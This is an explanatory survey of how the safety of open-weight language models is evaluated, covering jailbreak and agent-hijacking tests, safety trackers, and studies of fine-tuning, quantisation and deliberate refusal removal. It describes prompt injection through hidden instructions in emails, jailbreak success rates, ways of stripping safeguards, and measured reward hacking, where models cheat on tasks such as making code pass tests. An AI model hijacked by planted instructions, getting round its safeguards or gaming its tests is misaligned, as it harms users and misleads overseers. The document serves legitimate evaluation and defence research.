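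The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a broader comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on the American university scale. The graders based their grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table leaves out two of the six areas they graded, existential safety and governance.

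| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
| Zhipu | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | D |
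| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D− |

The risk assessment grade covers testing for dangerous capabilities, how hard the developer tried to bring those capabilities out, and whether it let outsiders test the model before release. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The reviewers could credit only disclosed work, so these companies may have run tests that they didn't disclose. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. Zhipu did, and the reviewers found it more open than other Chinese developers, but it had no published safety framework.

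Neither a company's nationality nor the openness of its models reliably predicts its grade. A European company received the lowest score, and xAI, whose leading models are closed, scored below Zhipu and Alibaba.

Zhipu and Alibaba also did better than Meta on current harms, an area that includes scores on public safety benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with stronger benchmark results than the reviewers expected and tells Mistral to improve its weak results. A developer can evidently write little about safety and still train a model that does fairly well on the tests. The area also includes an indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which puts companies that publish their weights at a disadvantage.

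These grades are for companies and can be misleading about particular models. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the release of GLM-5.2, and assessed each company's testing of its flagship model at the time. Meta's flagship was the closed Muse Spark, so the company's D+ is weak evidence about Muse Spark Open. The institute did not grade Moonshot, Nvidia or Amazon.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

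CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests through Zhipu's service or another host's might give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI used a version with eight bits per parameter, half the precision of the original, because Zhipu appeared to serve that version to customers. CAISI reproduced Zhipu's own scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that neither the lower precision nor a wrong setting had hurt the model's performance.

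The first of the evaluation's three parts measured ability. CAISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards to make the comparison between open and closed models more equal, but all the models still had the refusals that their developers had trained into them.

| Hacking test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
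| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, as AISI had on its narrow tasks. On ExploitBench each model could send 300 messages per task. On CTF-Archive-Diamond CAISI set a budget of one million weighted tokens, which it counted as follows:

budget used = output tokens + 0.23 × new input tokens + 0.02 × all input tokens

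The last term counts total input because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 792,000 weighted tokens: 300,000 for output, 92,000 for new input and 400,000 for total input. A model that solves puzzles slowly could use up its token budget before it finishes, so an attacker who let it run longer might get more out of it than CAISI did.

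### Hijacking an agent

The second part tested agent hijacking. Suppose an AI agent reads its user's email, and an attacker sends an email with an instruction to forward every password reset to another address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it, and the user is the victim.

CAISI built a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid instructions for each of four harmful tasks in each of those three places, which gave 12 combinations. For every model and combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and measured that attack on a separate set. The separate set matters because the winning attack may have succeeded partly by luck on the first.

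None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already on the internet. CAISI therefore also used a program that wrote new attacks for each model, tested them and kept searching for better ones. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test is more informative about a determined attacker, but much narrower, since CAISI ran it on only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack, with five repetitions.

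### Refusing harmful requests

For the third part, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cybercrime, such as planning an attack or avoiding security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent each model the requests first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

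CAISI also counted how many of the relevant details each response contained, using a separate list of keywords for each question. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. StrongREJECT's developers had found the same effect in other models. The test has only 30 requests, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate by more than three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

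The result was very different when CAISI gave the model tasks to carry out instead of a question to answer. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many of the 300 permitted messages a model completed before the model or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks are too few to show that it never would, since a model that refused 26% of such tasks on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten without refusing, but the contrast with the first test is large enough to be real.

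Both results make sense if GLM-5.2 mainly responds to the stated purpose of a request. Security professionals build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a request to build one is not clearly criminal, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to them. But a criminal can leave out their purpose, and a refusal test of openly malicious requests doesn't measure how much help that person would get.

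GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the results are weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 was probably the hardest of the leading open models to hijack and refused openly criminal requests fairly well, but it gave unrestricted help with exploits, a mix of results that no single safety score could have shown.

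### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. They first published it four days before Moonshot released the weights, and they say the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of tests.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a gap of two or three points between models may not reflect a real difference, but Kimi's lead was much larger. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

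The institutes also had Kimi attempt AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one run, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. That run shows that Kimi can take over a small, undefended network without human help once it has a way in, although AISI had deliberately designed the network so that the attack could be completed.

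Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI tested no biology and no hijacking.

More organisations examined GLM-5.3. Zhipu announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI, a part of NIST since renamed CAISSI, published an assessment of the model's hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, report that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

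Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In their simulations, simple techniques got past the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The comparison with Claude is less reliable than the finding about GLM-5.3, because Anthropic sells a competing product, chose the attacks, and tested Claude with its safeguards in place. An attacker targeting Claude would also look for techniques that work on it. The GLM-5.3 finding is consistent with what CAISI and AISI saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, neither of which refused to develop exploits. It also suggests that Zhipu's two weeks of extra work achieved little, at least against these attacks.

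Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This result shows that the model can complete those attacks, but not how reliably. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is a problem for honest users too, and tests of capability and refusal would not have detected it.

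Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own evaluation on October 30. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with the claim in Zhipu's model card, which is useful because Zhipu had a commercial reason to present its model as powerful.

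A capability score for an open model is better read as a minimum, because additional training can make the model more capable. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use the same base of about 700 billion parameters. Zhipu attributes every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. CAISI had correctly measured what GLM-5.2 could do as released, but within two months, more training on the same base had doubled its ability to exploit flaws.

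Nearly all of this work on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 concerned hacking. Hacking is easier to test than biology, because a program can check whether an attack worked and nobody has to handle a pathogen. It was also the area where these models had improved most visibly. The evidence on hacking does not show that these models are safe in other areas.

### Two public trackers

CAISI's reports cover one or a few models at a time. Two companies publish safety results for many models side by side, and both lists were current in December 2026.

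The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54 models. They use single messages and longer conversations designed to gradually overcome a model's refusals, and the score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Another benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating on an ordinary task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

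| Closed model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Closed models differ widely from one another. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards, and 12 for Gemini 4 Neon's. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs, 23 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

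Gray Swan also holds public competitions, with more than a million dollars in prizes so far, in which people try to make unnamed models misbehave. It uses the attacks as material for its benchmarks. In the November 2026 competition, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open models, at 11.4%. Assuming again that attempts are independent, ten attempts would break Terra about 3% of the time and Nemotron about 70%.

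One open model finishing last doesn't show that open models in general are easier to break. The average rate also hides big differences among attackers. Gray Swan's results page for the competition lists 4,508 participants, only 1,179 of whom succeeded at all. A skilled attacker would do much better than the average.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its list of changes for December 2 includes results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name the company has used for models it hardens against attack. The company publishes a policy on its independence, but it ranks its own product alongside other companies' models.

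Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces the second tracker, a Safety Index dated December 1 that covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, including OR-Bench, which measures needless refusals, and Meta's CyberSecEval. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreaks.

The index gives models harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The final score is an average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. As an illustration, suppose refusal counts twice as much in a simple average:

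score = (2 × harmful requests refused + harmless requests answered) / 3

A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones scores 90. A model that refuses everything scores 67, which puts it above one that refuses 55% of the harmful requests and answers 85% of the harmless ones, which scores 65. Whether this ranking is right depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and the weighting assumes a particular answer.

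Artificial Analysis avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the first version of its index to harms that almost everybody condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and has put off testing malicious use of software tools. The index would therefore probably miss the kind of help that GLM-5.2 gave CAISI, which involved using tools on a task with no stated criminal purpose.

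Artificial Analysis chose the harms with advice from industry partners. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and Gray Swan and Hugging Face were among its supporters. Nvidia also makes models, so it helped choose the risks that developers like itself will be tested on. The two trackers also share some assumptions because one company contributed to both.

### Is the comparison between open and closed models fair?

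Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters those services apply. It runs open models on local machines without such filters. CAISI did much the same when it tested GLM-5.2 for safeguards and hijacking. If an open model refuses less often in these tests, the reason could be weaker training, the missing filters, or both.

Suppose two developers have identical models that each comply with 10% of harmful requests. One releases its model openly, while the other keeps its model closed and adds a filter that catches nine out of ten harmful answers. In a safety test, the open model will comply 10% of the time and the closed one 1%, although both models were trained equally well.

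Artificial Analysis defends its method as a simulation of how a motivated actor could use each model. This is a good argument when the user intends harm. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent can run an open model without a filter but cannot switch off the filters on OpenAI's servers. For that person, the open model does comply 10% of the time and OpenAI's model 1%. Testing the open model with a filter would give it credit for a protection that the most dangerous users would never install.

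Most people instead use an open model through a hosting company or their employer's software, and whoever runs the service can add filters. Meta publishes a free family of filter models, Llama Guard, for this purpose. In its evaluation in Nature, DeepSeek rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the risk controls from DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek was judging its own product, but the result is plausible because closed developers also rely on filters. A hospital that chose a chatbot by its place in the Safety Index might reject an open model that would have been safe behind a good filter.

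The argument about motivated users does not apply to agent hijacking. Hijacking harms whoever runs the model, so a sensible company will add every protection it can. CAISI tested the closed models with their protections on, but it tested GLM-5.2 without added protections because a company running that model itself would start without them. The test therefore probably understates how well a careful company could defend GLM-5.2. The lack of added protections also makes the model's perfect result against public attacks more impressive.

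Different questions call for different set-ups, and no single comparison can answer them all.

| Question | How to test the open model | How to test the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| How much help could a determined criminal get? | No filters, and with its refusals trained away | The public service, filters on |
| Which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably? | No filters | No filters |
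| Which model would be safer in a hospital's chatbot? | With the filters the hospital would use | The service the hospital would buy |

To answer the second question, testers need the closed developer's cooperation. CAISI already has it, since it ran its capability tests on closed models with the filters off. If it also ran the refusal tests on those versions, readers could see how much of the American lead in biology comes from training and how much from filters. To answer the third question, a tracker could test each open model twice, once alone and once with a standard free filter. Artificial Analysis already shows open-weight models in a separate chart. These models are all tested under the same conditions, so differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between open and closed models.

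The method that Artificial Analysis and CAISI use comes closest to answering the first question, but it leaves the open model's trained refusals in place, and a determined criminal would remove them. CAISI says that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, and that CAISI's results measure only how easily a user can misuse the model through prompts. Testing without filters therefore still understates the risk of open models in the hands of the most dangerous users.

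## Does a safety result still hold after others modify the model?

CAISI tested one set of GLM-5.2 weights, stored at eight bits per parameter and run without filters. Many people run modified versions, such as a four-bit copy, a version fine-tuned on legal documents, or one trained to stop refusing. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives. As Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, people who make a smaller copy of a model usually check only that it is still capable and assume its refusals are unchanged.

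Modification can weaken safeguards by accident or on purpose, and the two cases call for different measurements. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot needs to know how its own version behaves. Someone assessing misuse needs to know about the most harmful model that anyone could make from the released one. If w is the released model and M(w, b) is the set of models that a person with budget b could turn it into, that quantity is:

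worst-case harm = the maximum of harm(m) over every m in M(w, b)

An ordinary benchmark measures harm(w) for a single member of the set. Nobody can test every member, so even a determined evaluator finds only a lower bound on the worst-case harm.

### Fine-tuning without bad intentions

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless collections of instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses afterwards, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

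Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, tested how reliable such measurements are. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on about 14,600 examples from each dataset. They repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. They gave 440 harmful requests to each of the 150 versions they had saved. For every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the model fulfilled, but the size of the rise depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama version fulfilled 73% of the requests and another, trained with a different seed, fulfilled 82%. A researcher who trained one model with a new defence and one without could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the defence.

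The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral published before instruction training, which often fail to answer requests of any kind. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the rise came from the models learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones. As a control, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and it was much less harmful than the versions trained on human answers. They concluded that new content causes the harm, but the control doesn't rule out the other explanation, because a model's own answers would also teach it little about following instructions.

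Other studies used models that had definitely received safety training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful with little loss of ability. They searched for the training settings that did the most damage, so a typical user's fine-tuning would probably do less damage.

Fine-tuning models for medicine has had very different effects on their safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two existing derivatives fine-tuned for medicine. On high-risk medical questions, the score for unsafe responses was 1.6 for the original, 4.8 for one derivative and 61.2 for the other, UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients, and found UltraMedical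 consistently safer than its general-purpose counterpart. Across the 14 medical derivatives in that study, safety did not change significantly overall, although the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models got worse.

These results can both be right, because fine-tuning on medical questions might teach a model to answer almost any medical question but leave it cautious about commands to a robot. A hospital that relied on only one of the tests would still reach the wrong conclusion about the other use. *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces software for detecting and repairing safety damage from fine-tuning, found that such damage was common across 16 pairings of model and subject but varied with both. It recommends testing each version of a model on several benchmarks.

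Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken the filters that a hosting company puts around a model. Many of these filters are language models, and companies fine-tune them to suit their own rules. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), harmless fine-tuning of one such filter raised the share of successful attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. A company that customised both its chatbot and its filter could weaken both protections without noticing.

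### Quantisation and merging

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation doesn't train a model on anything new, but it rounds the weights, which changes nearly all of them slightly. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their four-bit copies and found that safety got better in some cases and worse in others.

Meta's Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before four-bit quantisation and 34.8% after. The quantised copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not a real gain in judgement. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful on a different test, which measures whether a model continues a reply that has begun to comply. According to an automated judge, harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written each reply, and estimated a larger rise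 of 19 points, with a range of 6 to 33. The third model showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same overall size as the rounding errors. Their average effect on behaviour was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour, and shrinking them shrank it. The effect therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors in each copy. Neither the number of bits nor a check of general quality predicts it. The format that most damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text, for example, had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B's safety.

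Neither of the models that shifted in other formats did so in Q4_K_M, a common four-bit GGUF format. An earlier audit that Kaya cites found the same pattern on a larger scale. Some formats changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but Q4_K_M never changed them by more than three. These results are reassuring for the many people who download that format, although they may not hold for much larger models.

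Kaya's eight-bit copies had about the same overall rate of harmful replies as the originals, which somewhat supports CAISI's use of an eight-bit GLM-5.2. But the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, so an evaluator who looked only at a few striking examples could wrongly conclude that eight-bit quantisation had made a model less safe, or safer.

Small changes in the rate can also mislead. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one quantisation method lowered the share of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 83.3% to 78.7%, while Google's Gemma-7B stayed at about 93%. Llama's scores had a standard deviation of more than three points, so most of its drop could be due to chance.

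There is less evidence about merging. Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that common merging methods can give the merged model one source model's poor safeguards along with another's skills. This matters because hobbyists often merge models they did not make and have not tested.

### Deliberate removal

A person who wants a model without refusals can usually get one. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and modification. They used StrongREJECT to score the harmfulness of each result from 0 to 1. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test.

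Each of the 21 models had a version that scored above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst cases scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results, so size alone does not protect a model.

The limit on lost ability was important. When the researchers removed it, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. A model that damaged will accept any request but may be unable to give useful help, and a test that counted only refusals would have rated it among the most dangerous.

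A criminal doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards personally. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Refusals are easy to remove because safety training changes a model less than its behaviour suggests. Researchers have found that fine-tuning tends to leave a model's abilities intact under a thin "wrapper", so the knowledge needed to answer a refused request is still in the weights. They have also found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply.

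Further training can remove nearly all of a model's refusals, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model responded safely to about 98% or more of jailbreak attempts in every category. For internal testing, OpenAI also trained a version to comply with unsafe requests. That version refused close to 0% of them and kept its general ability. The 98% figure is useful to a company that plans to run gpt-oss as released. It may also reflect some protection against casual misuse, since many people won't look for another version, but it provides almost no information about what a determined attacker could do.

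Once someone has removed a model's refusals, the harm it can cause depends on its capabilities. Adding capabilities is much harder than removing refusals, so a capability evaluation remains informative about modified versions that don't exist yet. The evaluation has to be demanding, giving the model the tools and extra training that an attacker would use.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

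OpenAI carried out such an evaluation before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model in biology and hacking, and whether its release would add to what people could already do with other open models.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role by applying OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser, and another to be as good as possible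 at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The table gives the main biology results.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
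|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Better | Worse | About level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Worse | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Better than all three |

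The released gpt-oss scored zero on the first of these tests because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and less from specialised training, which required the most expertise. An attacker with far less money could therefore probably have achieved much of the gain.

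SecureBio ran four further tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

For hacking, by contrast, there were no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the tests. Training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three points below o3. Other ways of improving its performance added four points at most. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures were general, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but they would attract attention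 on a live system.

OpenAI's internal rules define "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this training. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

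Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with other open models. OpenAI did not fine-tune the three rivals or give them the same tools. Their worst-case scores would probably have been higher if it had, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the comparison suggests. But this also means that nobody had established how dangerous the existing open models were, so the small increase is only partly reassuring. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one looks like a small step.

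The study may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. It used small specialised datasets and simple tools, and it did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a new laboratory test whose answers were not on the internet. It rejected an urgent suggestion to measure how much an open model helps an attacker who already has a closed one. The test would have used the closed model for every question it would answer and the open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in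 questions, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is reasonable, but it implies that the tests could not measure one of the main advantages an open model might offer a criminal, which is answering questions that a closed model refuses.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues more broadly that evaluators often fail to say whom they are worried about, and proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI was more explicit than most, but it simulated a rich and skilled attacker and judged the result by a standard that concerns novices. That standard suits the simulation only if a skilled group modifies the model and novices use it, which is quite possible with a model that anyone can copy.

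Zhang also reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3 on hands-on knowledge, whereas according to the study, its fine-tuned version scored one point above o3. o3 is also ahead in the model card. A difference this small is best treated as a tie.

The study's conclusion applies to gpt-oss in August 2025, and newer open models are far more capable, especially at hacking. Its method will stay useful for longer than its conclusion. When Casper and colleagues first circulated their paper later that year, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

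### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. OpenAI cut some biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, with no obvious effect. Compared with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data didn't have the same cut, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability.

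A more thorough filter worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and differed in how much biology they removed from the training data.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list related to biological threats and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the main training data. An optional second stage used a small language model to identify harmless documents among the rest and keep them too. The strictest version skipped this stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, between 8% and 9.4% of documents. Running the full filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

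The researchers used the biology questions in WMDP to test what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version that did not show the model any answer options. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense were as good as the unfiltered model's.

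To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the kind of material they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained resistant through more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, a test for accidental damage, did not restore any of the missing knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative defence applied after training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous topic.

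Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the text in the prompt.

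How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can give a model the right document could also read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field. The same may be true of models, in which case a model without the relevant knowledge would still be less useful to an attacker. Nobody had tested this directly in large models when they wrote.

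The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at two dollars per GPU-hour, and an attacker could easily afford to run it longer. Finding suitable training material may be a bigger obstacle, since WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. But nobody knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, and much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet AISI found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5. The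 filtering may still have made Kimi worse at hacking, but outsiders have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

The biology results come from small models that, even without filtering, could barely pass the original WMDP test. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless science left after filtering.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that the model has dangerous knowledge and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights w that minimise:

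loss on ordinary tasks(w) + λ × harm(w after the simulated attack)

A larger λ gives more weight to resistance and less to keeping the model useful. Both terms matter because a developer could make a model perfectly resistant by making it useless.

A fair test therefore uses attacks that the defence did not train for, then measures both harmfulness and ability. Hossain and colleagues did this with five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the inventors of various defences. A method called TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

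They also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to less than 10%, about what guessing would achieve, and the models still became harmful after an attack.

The defences did better against a weak attacker, limited to 64 training steps with only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, once tuned for this situation, cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned defence left a score of at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore be worth having against accidental damage or half-hearted misuse, even though they don't stop a serious attacker.

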